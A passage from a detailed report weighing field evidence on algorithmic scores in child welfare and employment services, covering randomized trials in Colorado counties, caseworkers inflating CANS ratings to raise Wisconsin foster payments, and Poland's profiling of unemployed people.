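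The standard error also gives a rough idea of the missing sample size. If the scores covered most of the scale and teams screened in about half of the referrals, a standard error of 0.04 implies about 60 to 150 scored referrals. Two changed decisions would then be about 1 to 3 percent of those referrals.

A more basic problem is that an association between scores and decisions doesn't measure how much the scores influenced the decisions. In the invented example below, two offices each handle 100 referrals with low scores and 100 with high scores.

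| | Would screen in without the score (low / high) | Screen in after seeing it (low / high) | Association with the score | Net change in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 30 / 70 | 30 / 70 | Strong | 0 |
| Office B | 60 / 40 | 50 / 50 | None | 20 |

Workers in Office A ignore the score, but their decisions match it because they read the same family histories that the model uses. In Office B, the score changes at least 20 decisions, but the regression shows no effect.

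The transcripts are much better evidence. Because each team stated a preliminary decision before it looked at the score, the researchers could hear whether the score changed that decision. The method can still miss some influence. A team that was undecided when it saw a score of 8 had no clear decision to change, and workers who expect a score at the end of the meeting may pay more attention to family history from the start.

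### Deciding in front of a camera

The workers knew that researchers were recording them. When one asked whether the meeting was part of the research, a colleague replied, "this is why they're watching us". Wildeman and colleagues think the workers probably didn't censor themselves much, because they chatted freely about their personal lives and did not know what the researchers wanted to find out.

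Small talk is only modest reassurance that workers behaved normally on camera. A worker who is happy to discuss a weekend trip while being filmed may still avoid saying that the team should follow the score to stay out of trouble. Filming could also have made teams more careful to consult the score and more eager to give a professional reason for rejecting it. The recordings are strong evidence of the arguments workers were willing to make in front of colleagues and researchers, but weaker evidence that nobody quietly deferred to the score or resented it.

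Outsiders can't check the coding against the transcripts, because the agreement with the county forbids sharing them and requires the researchers to destroy them eventually. None of the four researchers helped develop the tool. They thank two people for comments on drafts, and the DCDA's developers credit both as leaders of the project at Douglas County. Such feedback is common when an agency supplies the data, though the county had an interest in how the study described its staff.

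The recordings also come from the tool's first months, when everyone was new to it. The county has since updated the DCDA, and the teams moved to virtual meetings during the pandemic. As workers became more familiar with the score, they might have used it more or stopped paying attention to it. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that the small effects of a similar score in another western county faded over time.

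### The randomized trial

The filmed meetings were part of a larger experiment. The county introduced the DCDA as a year-long randomized trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Each morning an administrator used an online randomizer to decide which RED teams would see scores. The other teams worked as they always had, so comparing the two groups measures the effect of access to the score, which the regression could not do.

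Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman published the trial in 2025 as *Algorithms and Decision-Making*. According to their abstract in the American Economic Association's *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024), they studied decisions to investigate, how long those decisions took, repeat referrals and placements in foster care.

The effects on decisions were small. According to Wildeman and colleagues' summary, teams with access to the score were no less likely to screen out low-risk referrals but slightly more likely to screen in high-risk ones. They suggest that workers may have been especially afraid of missing a child in danger. Both decisions that changed in the transcripts fit this pattern, since a high score made the team more cautious.

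Access to the score also saved a little time. In its 2024 review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites a 2023 version of the trial, which put the saving at about 5 percent per referral, or a little over half a minute of a 12-minute discussion. Teams may have ended discussions sooner when the score matched their own view. The 2023 version also reported that staff relied less on the score when they had better information from other sources, much as the filmed teams did when they knew about a stepparent or a counselor.

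The design probably made the effects look somewhat smaller than they were. Team members changed daily, so a caseworker could see scores one day and work without them the next. By then the worker might have learned to pay more attention to family history, or to guess the score, which would make the two groups more alike.

The trial also had little power to show whether children were better off. *Better Together?* attributes this to pandemic disruption and the way the county randomized. When a county assigns whole teams, every referral in a meeting depends on the same few people, so 200 referrals provide less information than 200 separate assignments would. The trial was too small to show whether the extra investigations of high-risk families protected some children or only sent caseworkers to more homes.

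## Two field studies of showing and withholding the score

A larger trial in another Colorado county better tests whether children benefit when workers can see a score and use it as they like. In *Better Together?*, the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills report that workers in the trial who had the score investigated no more high-scoring families than workers without it. Yet children whose teams could see a score went on to have fewer hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. Haim and Vaithianathan studied a county that could display scores only in the morning. They found small changes in decisions, but their comparison is much weaker than the trial's, and they had no hospital records.

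### Assigning the score by family

Grimon and Mills ran their study in one of Colorado's largest counties, where three or four teams of about five workers met each weekday morning and sent about 30 percent of referrals for investigation. From November 2020 to March 2022, software randomly assigned each family to have its score shown or withheld. When a worker entered the referral number, the tool displayed either the score or nothing. A family kept its original assignment if it was reported again. The Douglas County study randomized by team and day, so a family reported again there could switch groups.

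The workers knew what kinds of records went into the score, that it predicted removal from home within two years, and that it didn't use the current allegation. Their training included examples in which the score alone would mislead them. Under state law, workers must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no history, and they can't investigate a family with a long history if the new report doesn't describe abuse or neglect. Managers encouraged teams to consult the score but didn't require them to.

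The tool showed no reasons for a particular score, and the county and the developers had agreed not to disclose which of several hundred candidate variables the final model used. The screen showed the chance of removal at each score, from under 0.5 percent at 1 to 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20. As in Douglas County, though, workers seem to have discussed only the 1 to 20 number. They wrote it in their notes for at least 73 percent of the children who had a score available.

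### Fewer hospital visits

The final sample has 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records, which the tool's developers did not have. Unlike an agency's finding of abuse, a hospital's record of a broken arm doesn't depend on whether a caseworker has visited.

They counted six kinds of visit, starting 30 days after the referral: high-priority visits, injuries, emergency visits that better care might have prevented, exposure to drugs or alcohol, assault or self-harm, and diagnoses of maltreatment. They then put the six counts on a common scale and averaged them into a harm index. Most such visits are unrelated to abuse, but an unusually high number of them is a warning sign.

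| Outcome | Without score | Change with score | 95% range | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.050 | −0.099 to −0.001 | 0.046 |
| Injury visits per 100 children | 16.6 | −3.4 | −7.1 to +0.3 | 0.068 |
| High-priority visits per 100 children | 54.3 | −6.9 | −15.3 to +1.5 | 0.112 |
| Children in the worst 1% on the index | 1.5% | −0.9 points | −1.5 to −0.3 | 0.004 |

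The drop in injury visits is about 21 percent, but the data are compatible with anything from a 43 percent drop to a 2 percent rise. Children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the harm index than other children, and the average effect is about a ninth of that difference.

The most striking result is a 60 percent fall in the share of children with extreme harm, but it is based on only about 47 children across both groups, and Grimon and Mills had not planned that test in advance. They had preregistered the six kinds of visit but not the method of combining them. Most other methods give similar results. A simple count of distinct visits falls by 13 percent, with a p-value of 0.10.

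The estimates have also changed between drafts. The January 2025 version reported a 29 percent fall in child injuries. Earlier versions reported strong statistical evidence that the score reduced gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others, but the researchers later traced that result to a problem with a software command. In the latest version, the estimated gaps still shrink by more than half, but the changes are not statistically significant.

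Mistakes in the random assignment add some doubt. Software overwrote the original assignments of 238 children, so Grimon and Mills left them out. An attempted repair then moved 80 children from the group without scores to the group with them. Under the extreme assumption that those 80 had the lowest possible harm, the main effect shrinks to −0.041 and its p-value rises to 0.10. The repair also made large sibling groups with no listed mother more likely to get a score, and the researchers corrected for this statistically.

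The trial is still the best evidence on whether showing a score to screening teams protects children. All six kinds of visit became less common, and the share of children with any hospital visit barely changed, so families probably weren't just avoiding hospitals. But the main result is only barely statistically significant, and a second trial of the same size could easily find no clear effect.

### Better choices without more agreement

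The teams that saw the scores did not investigate more families overall, or more high-scoring families. The chance of an investigation was nearly the same in both groups across the scale. Grimon and Mills argue that the teams that saw the scores instead made better choices among families with similar scores.

Their main evidence comes from the children whose referrals the teams closed. Random assignment made the two groups of families alike at the start, and the agency did not investigate the closed referrals. If these children suffered less harm when teams had scores, the teams had probably recognized better which children needed a visit. Harm among them was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the score, although the range for the difference runs from −0.125 to just above zero. Investigators, who did not normally see the scores, found injuries on 11 percent of the children they visited when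 the team had a score and 6 percent when it did not.

Grimon and Mills think the score, a summary of old records, helped teams judge new reports because it saved workers the effort of piecing together the family's history and turned their attention to what had changed. A mother with four old reports about drinking might now be sober, or might have a new partner whom nobody has checked. The score doesn't include either fact, but seeing it might prompt a worker to ask about them.

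The discussion notes give this account some support. When a score was available, the share of children whose notes mentioned siblings or custody rose by 4.1 percentage points from 59 percent (p = 0.059). The share whose notes used words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", rose by 4.3 points from 65 percent (p = 0.039). Both changes are small, and the measures are crude. The researchers chose the word lists to fit their ideas about how the tool might work, and the word "prior" in a note doesn't show what the team thought about the past.

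The benefits were also concentrated in difficult referrals. When the notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear", harm was about 0.10 standard deviations lower if the team could see the score. There was no difference for other referrals. This fits the idea that the score helped teams when they were unsure, which is also when some Allegheny screeners said it helped them.

The trial can't establish that the number itself mattered, because any reminder to think about family history might have worked as well, as Grimon and Mills acknowledge. They have a partial check because, for 11 percent of the children assigned a score, workers looked for it but a temporary fault kept them from getting it. Those children did no better than the ones assigned no score, which suggests that opening the tool was not enough. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit as large as the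 main effect.

Racial differences in investigations may have narrowed too. Without the score, teams investigated Black children 19 percentage points more often than other children with similar scores. Access to the score reduced the overall gap by an estimated 13 points, with a standard error of 11, so the change could be due to chance. The reduction is larger and statistically significant among low-scoring children. However, the sample contains only 170 Black children, and the result isn't significant in the version of the test that the researchers had registered.

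### Agreement with a score and benefit from it

Counting how often staff agree with a tool may not be enough to show whether it works, although an agency may start there. In an invented example, a county receives 100 referrals, half with high scores and half with low ones, and can investigate 30. Twelve of the children are in danger, eight with high scores and four with low.

| | Without the score | With the score | Following the score alone |
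|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring referrals investigated | 15 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Low-scoring referrals investigated | 15 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Decisions that agree with the score | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Children in danger who get a visit | 6 of 12 | 9 of 12 | At most 8 of 12 |

Agreement with the score means investigating a high-scoring family or closing a low-scoring one. When teams see the score, agreement stays at 50 percent, but they visit three more children in danger because they ask better questions about each family. Agreement rises to 80 percent when teams follow the score alone, and they miss all four endangered children with low scores.

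The Colorado teams' decisions about the highest-scoring families resemble the middle column. Among children who scored 20 and whose referrals the teams closed, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team had no score and 0.1 above when it had one. The difference has a p-value of 0.07, so it is suggestive at best. If it is real, the workers who overrode high scores were mostly choosing the right families, and a rule forcing them to investigate every child who scored 20 would have added many visits for little gain.

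The agency had already investigated about 30 percent of the highest-scoring children in the previous year and might have learned nothing new from visiting them again. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers considered this, but can't observe it directly.

They also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated only the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They assumed that the children left out under this rule would have come to no extra harm, which favored the rule. Even so, workers who had the score did about as well as the rule or slightly better, and the rule would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families.

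Closer agreement with the score can also accompany benefits. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. These supervisors acted more in line with the score than Colorado's screening teams did. Access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, changed little for the others, and reduced later reports of maltreatment. Later reports are a less independent measure than hospital visits, though, because children in foster care are observed differently from children at home.

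### Scores in the morning only

Haim and Vaithianathan studied a large western county that introduced its tool in December 2021. Teams could see the score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones because of a technical limit in the county's case management system, rather than random assignment. Each session lasted an hour and covered up to four referrals. The county told the supervisor leading each session to treat the score as one more piece of information and otherwise run the discussion as before.

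This resembles random assignment if the session a referral goes to is unrelated to the level of danger in the family. Reports that arrive in the evening tend to go to a morning team, and those that arrive in the morning tend to go to an afternoon team. The same agency handles both under the same law. If the two sets of families and workers were alike, a difference in decisions could be attributed to the score.

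The morning and afternoon sessions were not quite alike. After the launch, the average score was 11 in both, but morning teams investigated 48 percent of children and afternoon teams 37 percent. Reports from medical staff and allegations of parental substance abuse were somewhat more common in the afternoon. Supervisors could also move referrals to the afternoon when a morning team had no time for them, and workers signed up for sessions that suited their schedules. As in Douglas County, workers could also apply what they had learned from seeing scores in sessions without scores.

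Researchers often deal with lasting differences of this kind by comparing the gap before and after a change:

effect = (morning − afternoon, after launch) − (morning − afternoon, before launch)

The gap after the launch was 11 percentage points. For illustration, if it had been 14 points before the launch, the estimated effect of the score would be −3 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the gap would otherwise have stayed the same, and it requires knowing which session handled each referral before the launch. Haim and Vaithianathan describe this as their design in their abstract, but in their discussion of limitations they write that they could not use it because unreliable timestamps prevented them from separating the earlier sessions. Their published estimates also include no separate term for morning sessions, so a habit that morning teams already had before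 the launch could look like an effect of the tool.

### Small effects that depend on the comparison

In a sample of about 22,800 observations, the screen-in rate was about 47 percent without the score and 3.6 percentage points lower when the score was available, with a standard error of 1.1 points. The researchers report that the score reduced investigations of low-risk families and did not affect investigations of high-risk ones. That fits their analysis of referrals where the team actually used the tool, but supervisors chose when to use it and may have chosen unusual cases.

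The analysis by availability, which avoids that problem, gives a different result on whether the score led teams to investigate more high-risk families. After all adjustments, the estimated change was −3.7 points for families in the lowest risk category, which could be due to chance, and about +5 points for families in the second-highest category.

The results for later reports also conflict. In one comparison, children were 3.2 percentage points less likely to be reported again within two years if the team had used the tool. In another, with a smaller sample, 56 percent of children were reported again when the team used the tool, compared with 51 percent when it did not. Neither comparison used random assignment, and neither is good evidence that the tool made children safer or less safe.

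Haim and Vaithianathan separately tested the effect of the display, which sorted scores into five colored categories. They compared families just below and just above each boundary, whose predicted risks were almost the same. Families just above the boundary between orange and red were investigated more often than those just below it, but families just above the lowest boundary were investigated less often, and the other boundaries showed no clear difference. Some workers may have read red as an instruction, although the county attached no recommendation to any category. The unexpected drop at the lowest boundary is a reason not to rely much on the result at any single boundary.

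Teams consulted the tool more often even as its effects faded. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that workers had either learned what they could from the score or stopped paying attention to it, and mention that the model may have become less accurate. If workers had learned to predict the score, as many Allegheny screeners could, seeing it would add little to what they knew, and a fading effect would not mean that the tool had failed. The researchers also suggest that agencies could require a written reason for closing a high-scoring referral. This would raise agreement, but the Colorado trial gives little reason to expect it to protect more children.

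### How the two studies compare

| | Randomized trial | Morning-session study |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Large, mostly white Colorado county; teams of about five | Large western county with more Black families; a supervisor and up to three caseworkers |
| Who could have a score | Families assigned at random | Referrals discussed in the morning |
| What workers were told | The inputs, the predicted outcome and examples of misleading scores | To treat the score as additional information |
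| Outcomes | Hospital visits, decisions, removals, later reports | Decisions, removals, later reports |
| Main weakness | Imprecise estimates and some assignment errors | No reliable way to separate the score from the time of day |

The trial deserves more weight than the second study, which has far more observations but compares sessions that may have differed from the start. Both studies have ties to the research group that builds the tools. Vaithianathan leads the group. Grimon and Mills are independent of it, but it supplied the scores and ran the random assignment for their trial.

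Better training might explain why the Colorado workers used the score well, but so might the larger teams, the different families or chance. Neither study varied how much workers knew about the model, so the results can't show whether more openness would have helped or whether secrecy would have done harm.

Neither study measured caseworkers' folk theories about what raised or lowered a score, although the Colorado supervisors correctly recalled at the end of the trial that the tool summarized family history and did not cover every kind of future risk. The researchers also did not plant wrong scores, so they could not repeat the accidental test that Allegheny's software fault had provided.

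Neither study examined gaming. Teams in the Colorado trial, like those in Douglas County, could not re-run a score during a meeting. But a hotline worker could still have left a relative off a referral before the tool calculated the score, and neither study would have detected it.

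## A Midwestern foster care agency: changing the answers to change the result

The AFST and the Colorado scores draw mostly on government records, but the result of the CANS questionnaire depends on the worker's own answers. Caseworkers at a foster care agency in Wisconsin routinely changed those answers to change a foster parent's monthly payment. Saxena and colleagues observed 55 meetings and interviewed 20 staff members between August 2019 and March 2020 at the agency, a private nonprofit that serves about 900 families and 1,300 children under contract to the state.

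Eighteen of the 20 people interviewed recognized that caseworkers were gaming CANS to raise payments. By comparison, the only evidence of gaming in Allegheny County is one ambiguous remark. Some percentages in the Wisconsin paper don't match their counts (18 of 20 people is given as 80 percent in places), but those for gaming do.

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) draws on two years of fieldwork and 80 meetings in the same state system. It also reports 20 interviews, apparently with the same people, since the job titles and years of experience match, so it adds detail but isn't independent confirmation. Only two of the 20 interviewees were case managers, who handle cases from day to day. Most were supervisors or consultants describing what case managers did. Neither paper estimates how many assessments contained altered ratings.

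### How a mental health assessment came to set pay

A worker using CANS rates a child's needs and strengths on 104 items, in areas such as trauma, behavior and school. John Lyons and the Praed Foundation wrote it, and Lyons helped Wisconsin adapt it, according to the Wisconsin State Legislature's *Summary of proposed rule*. It was mainly meant to help therapists, caseworkers and families communicate, by giving them one form for describing a child and planning services. Its score describes the child's current needs and doesn't predict an outcome, so it isn't strictly a risk score.

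Caseworkers complete CANS within 30 days of a child's arrival in a foster home and at least every six months after that. The ratings affect which mental health services the child gets and how much training the foster parents need. In February 2011 the state also began using them to set foster parents' pay. A child who needs constant supervision takes more of a foster parent's time and money, and the formula was meant to treat foster parents across the state alike. Saxena and Guha add that policymakers expected costs to fall as good care reduced children's needs.

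That year, Family Works, a foster care agency, commented that people would manipulate the tool to get a certain rate, according to the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Hearing Summary*. Kenosha Human Development Services objected that foster parents' pay would depend on symptoms that skilled foster parents reduce. The department replied that research had shown CANS to be reliable and valid, and that workers had to pass an exam every year to use it. An exam can show that a worker is able to rate a child accurately, but not that they will do so when a foster parent's income depends on the rating.

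### From ratings to a monthly payment

The formula appears in the Wisconsin State Legislature's *Supplemental payments, exceptional payments, initial clothing allowance, and retainer fee*, a rule in force since 2011. In its simplest form it is:

monthly payment = basic rate + (points × dollar amount)

Needs that the worker rates 2 (moderate) or 3 (intensive) add points, as do some ratings of a child's strengths, including the rating for a child with no identified strength. The basic rate depends on age. In 2026 it was $495 a month for children aged 5 to 11 in most foster homes, according to the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Understanding the Uniform Foster Care Rate* (2026). A point is worth $5.50, according to an undated letter from the department to foster parents.

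In an invented example, a caseworker assesses a nine-year-old and rates ten needs as 2 and none as 3. It is unclear from the rule how many points each rating earns, but if a 2 earns two points and a 3 earns three, the child has 20 points and the payment is $605. The foster parent objects that the last child brought in $700 and that they can't manage on less. The caseworker then raises five needs from 1 to 2 and eight others from 2 to 3, which increases the payment to $704.

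| | First ratings | After the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Needs rated 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Needs rated 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Points | 20 | 38 |
| Points × $5.50 | $110 | $209 |
| Basic rate | $495 | $495 |
| Monthly payment | $605 | $704 |

The caseworker has changed 13 ratings by only one step each. The most profitable step is from 1 to 2, which raises a rating's value from nothing to $11 a month. Honest workers could easily disagree about that step, since it may depend on whether a child's nightmares are a mild or moderate problem.

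One supervisor told Saxena and Guha that foster parents who had received $1,500 for a previous child treated that as their standard rate and demanded it for the next. Ratings alone would be hard-pressed to produce this figure. At $5.50 a point, even a 17-year-old, whose basic rate is $586, would need 167 points, or the top rating on 56 of the 104 items. Unless a point was worth more at the time, a $1,500 payment probably included an exceptional payment, an extra sum the agency can approve for particular needs.

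### Why caseworkers raised the ratings

The most pressing reason was to keep a child from having to move. Good foster homes were scarce. Eighteen interviewees considered the base payment too low, and supervisors recalled foster parents giving notice because they could no longer afford to keep a child. Children who move repeatedly find it harder to form lasting relationships, so a caseworker who thinks another $99 a month will prevent a move has a strong reason to raise the score by 18 points. Staff also said some foster parents took in several children mainly for the money and exaggerated the children's behavior at each review.

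Other motives had less to do with the child. One case manager said that workers filled in CANS "to produce a good rate and reduce the conflict with foster parents". A careful assessment can take hours and should draw on teachers and others who know the child, but caseworkers with heavy caseloads often spoke only to the foster parents, who had a financial interest in the answers. Two data specialists said that caseworkers' annual performance depended partly on submitting CANS on time. The researchers mention no comparable check on whether the ratings were right.

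Saxena and colleagues emphasize the loss of discretion most. Once a worker enters the ratings, the formula fixes the amount, and 18 interviewees were frustrated by how little room this left for judgment. The researchers' conclusion that gaming was caseworkers' only way to exercise discretion goes too far, because one supervisor told them that nobody needed to manipulate CANS. A worker could instead request an exceptional payment to cover transportation, therapy or school activities.

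But the request took extra time and needed a supervisor's approval, and workers were unlikely to think of it until the day before CANS was due. According to the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Foster Care Rate* (2021), a guide to the state's software, CANS points appear on the payment page automatically, but for an exceptional payment the worker has to select a category, type in an amount and sometimes write a justification.

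### Good care and lower pay

The formula also pays foster parents less when a child improves. Suppose the nine-year-old's foster parents arrange weekly therapy and soccer practice, and six months later six of the ten original needs have fallen from 2 to 1. An honest reassessment gives eight points and a payment of $539, $66 less than the first honest figure. The foster parents still have to drive to therapy and pay for soccer. Helping a child discover a talent can lower the payment too, because a child with no identified strength earns points. One supervisor said that some foster parents who worked hard for a child got half as much as others who made no effort.

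The Wisconsin Department of Children and Families held in 2011 that payments should fall when a child has fewer needs. This is reasonable if the payment is meant to cover the cost of care and a calmer child costs less to look after. It works badly when the child is calmer because of care the foster parents still have to provide. A caseworker who leaves the old ratings in place protects the foster parents from the cut, but anyone who reads the file will think the child isn't getting better.

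### Correcting a rating or gaming it

A foster parent who objects to a rate may be right. Foster parents can request a new rate at any time by describing the child's needs, according to the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Wisconsin Uniform Foster Care Rates*. Raising a rating is a correction if the foster parent reports nightmares that the caseworker didn't know about, but it is gaming if the caseworker has learned nothing new and only wants to reach $700.

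Some changes are harder to classify. One consultant told Saxena and Guha about a child whose manic depression returned every holiday season, when a foster parent had to quit work to provide full-time care. Staff raised the child's CANS ratings in advance, although CANS covers behavior over the past 30 days. This was gaming, since they chose the ratings to get a certain payment and the form no longer described the past month. But they had good reason to expect that the child would soon need the care.

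Eight of the 20 interviewees did not think gaming led to unethical or unsound decisions. A program director said, "I don't think we are gaming the algorithm." In the director's view, government policy is full of contradictions, frontline workers exist to make sense of it, and CANS is one more policy for them to bend in people's favor. This argument justifies the payment better than the rating, because a caseworker may well be the best judge of how much money a foster home needs, but the next person to read a 3 for anxiety will believe that the child is severely anxious.

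### A practice learned from colleagues

All the caseworkers had to pass the CANS certification. Half of the interviewees said new workers then learned from colleagues and experience how to game the tool. Saxena and Guha report that experienced workers taught newcomers how to get a higher payment without raising red flags, but don't describe the technique. Most case managers left within two years, so the practice survived only because staff kept passing it on.

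Managers in Allegheny withheld details of the AFST from screeners, who had to guess which way to change an answer. Workers in Wisconsin knew that worse CANS ratings brought in more money, which was all they needed to know to game the tool. Of the 20 interviewees, 17 did not think of CANS as an algorithm until the interviewer prompted them.

Certification could not prevent this, because a worker can know the correct rating and enter a different one. California will soon face the same problem on a larger scale. Starting in July 2027, or later if the software isn't ready, it plans to base foster care payments on CANS results instead of placement type, according to the advocacy group Children Now (2026). The state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reports that the governor's budget includes $2.3 million for CANS fidelity and training in 2026–27. Training may reduce honest mistakes, but Wisconsin's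 experience gives little reason to expect it to stop workers from deliberately entering false ratings.

### What altered ratings do to children and records

A false rating can help the child, because the foster parents get more money and the child may avoid another move. But the same ratings determine which services the child receives, and 12 of the 20 interviewees said gaming led to unnecessary services. A case manager gave the example of a child in therapy who is asked "why are you so sad?" and answers that they aren't. The state pays for these sessions, and the researchers worry about the effect on children who keep hearing that something is wrong with them. The researchers did not interview any children or foster parents, so the evidence of both benefit and harm comes from staff.

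Saxena and Guha report that when CANS recommended a residential care center and none had room, staff altered the scores so that they could place the child in a group home or foster home less able to meet the child's needs. In these cases, staff presumably lowered the ratings instead of inflating them. An analyst who subtracted a few points from every child's score to correct for inflation would make these records less accurate.

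People who use the records later can't tell which ratings are true. Agency staff used changes in CANS scores to judge whether a child's mental health was improving, and this influenced where children lived. The nine-year-old in the example started with 20 points and should have eight after six months of good care. If the caseworker enters 38 instead, to get the foster parents their $700, the child's needs will seem to have almost doubled. A supervisor comparing the two forms might then move the child out of a home that was helping. Saxena and colleagues report no case in which this happened, but the risk follows from using the same ratings to set pay and track progress.

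Data specialists told Saxena and Guha of several cases in which payments kept rising because of gaming. A rising payment isn't proof of gaming, because some children do get worse, and a clinical therapist pointed out that behavior often deteriorates when a child starts therapy. Comparing payments for different children in the same home would be more convincing, because if foster parents insist on their previous rate, payments should stay similar even when the children's needs are very different. Neither paper reports such a test.

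### Ratings and case notes in Washington State

Ratings can be unreliable even when nobody's pay depends on them. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, for example, found a mismatch between case notes and ratings on the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM) in 2,000 cases. Earlier researchers had coded the notes as numbers, which allowed an item-by-item comparison with the ratings.

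| Item | Notes describe a risk, but WARM rating is "no risk" | Notes describe no risk, but WARM rating is moderate or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| Economic hardship | 27.2% | Not reported |
| Child's difficult behavior | 13.2% | 7.7% |
| Child unable to protect themselves | 2.3% | 45.4% |

In almost a third of the cases where the notes described an unsafe home, the worker had rated that item as no risk. The researchers stress that these percentages don't measure WARM's accuracy. The same worker produced both accounts, and either could be wrong. They could also both be right. For example, a worker might rate sexual abuse as high risk because it happened, but write in the notes that the child's caregiver has since made the child safe.

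The study doesn't show that workers gamed WARM. They had a possible motive, because an overall rating of 2 or less on its scale of 0 to 5 led to a lighter investigation that did not require meeting the family. But the differences could also be due to faulty memory or a change in the family's situation. Many items also depend on a worker's impressions. One of the strongest predictors of the overall rating was how well the parents cooperated with the agency, which the worker scored without the parents' input.

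An auditor in Wisconsin who flagged every CANS form that disagreed with the case notes would probably catch many workers who had rushed, along with those who had changed ratings for money. The auditor would also miss anyone who had changed the notes to match the form.

### A team assessment that did not set pay

The Wisconsin agency had also developed its own assessment, called Seven Essential Ingredients (7ei). Its seven areas include the child's relationships, exposure to trauma and control of emotions, and the support available to caregivers. Saxena and colleagues saw staff use it in all 55 meetings. Caseworkers, supervisors and specialists discussed the areas most relevant to the family, agreed on scores and planned what to do next. For a child who had moved repeatedly, a team might spend most of its time on what triggered the child's outbursts and how to help the caregivers respond.

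The agency tracks the seven scores separately over time. Its leaders refused to combine them into one index because they believed people are more likely to manipulate an assessment when it is tied to a single measure. The researchers report no gaming of 7ei, and 17 of the 20 interviewees liked how it encouraged discussion.

The leaders may be right, but the comparison with CANS doesn't prove it, because the two assessments differ in other ways. A caseworker can't easily inflate a score that several colleagues have just discussed. The agency also invested heavily in training and supervision for 7ei. Most importantly, no foster parent's income depended on 7ei scores. CANS has many separate ratings too, and caseworkers inflated them because the state used the total to set foster parents' payments. If Wisconsin paid foster parents according to 7ei, a team that feared losing a placement could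 agree on worse scores.

The staff's enthusiasm is also weak evidence that 7ei helped children. Caseworkers often cited a study that found more stable placements, but of the interviewees, only the program director could locate it. Eleven interviewees complained that 7ei added to an already heavy workload. The state required CANS, so caseworkers had to complete both.

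## Poland: profiling unemployed people with undisclosed scoring rules

From 2014 to 2019, counselors in Polish labor offices interviewed each registered unemployed person, and a tool that depended on the counselors' answers sorted that person into one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the person could get. Counselors could override it, and the software logged each override. They changed fewer than 4 percent of the profiles, according to *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025). There is no similar count for Wisconsin, where caseworkers changed CANS ratings to change a payment.

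That figure covers only what counselors did after the result appeared. They had already decided how to ask each question and which answer to enter, and the override log did not record those decisions.

Most of the detailed research on the system comes from the sociologist Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and her colleagues. She also co-wrote *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), with Niklas and Szymielewicz, for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish watchdog group that later won a lawsuit over the scoring rules. Panoptykon (2016) describes the report as criticizing the system for being secretive and discriminatory.

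### Three profiles and too few places

When the labor ministry began designing the profiling system in 2012, Poland had more than two million registered unemployed people and little money to help them. In 2011, fewer than 13 percent got help from an employment program, such as training or a subsidized job. The law gave priority to groups such as the young and the long-term unemployed, but the priority groups included about 90 percent of the unemployed, so local offices chose whom to help. The ministry had no direct authority over these offices, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur argue that it used the profiling system to regain some control.

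| Profile | Employability, according to the tool | Help available | Share of the unemployed, 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | Mainly job offers; other programs in justified cases | About 2% |
| II | Average | The full range | 63–68% |
| III | Low | Very little in practice | 29–35% |

The law allowed a few programs for people in profile III, but local offices rarely ran them. People in this profile still kept the free health insurance that came with registration and did not have to look for work. Applicants therefore had a reason to aim for profile II if they wanted training, or profile III if they wanted only insurance.

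### From answers to a profile

The questionnaire had 24 questions. The software filled in eight from the office's records, including age, sex, education and time out of work. The counselor asked the other 16 and chose each answer from a fixed list. Each answer was worth 0 to 8 points, and more points meant lower employability.

The points belonged to two scales, "distance from the labor market" and "readiness" to work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur describe a formula of this kind:

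result = a × distance points + b × readiness points

Here a and b are fixed coefficients. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2020), in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, describe the score more simply, as a total out of 155 points. Anyone with more than 22 points and up to 59 went into profile II, and anyone with more than 59 went into profile III.

The example below simply adds up the points for an applicant, a 52-year-old woman. The point values are real, except for an invented figure for the remaining questions.

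| Fact or answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Female | 1 |
| Over 50 | 5 |
| No foreign language | 7 |
| Out of work for at least two years | 6 |
| Registered mainly for health insurance | 4 |
| Would not have registered if already insured | 4 |
| 17 other questions (invented) | 26 |
| **Total so far** | **53** |

The last question is whether she expects to find work on her own soon. She says that at her age nobody calls back, and that she needs the office to help her. The counselor could reasonably record this as either of two answers. The first, that she has a chance but needs support, adds no points and leaves her in profile II. The second, that she has no chance and the office should find her work, adds 7 points, which brings her to 60 and moves her into profile III.

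The points had little to do with people's real chances of finding a job. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, found that the designers had adjusted them to raise Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that measures how closely the answers on a scale correlate. Speaking no foreign language therefore carried more weight than being out of work for two years. The ministry had also decided in advance what share of people each profile should contain, first 20, 60 and 20 percent, and later 15, 70 and 15 percent.

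Like a CANS score, a profile did not predict an outcome that could later be checked, so it is hard to judge whether counselors were right to override it.

### What counselors and applicants knew

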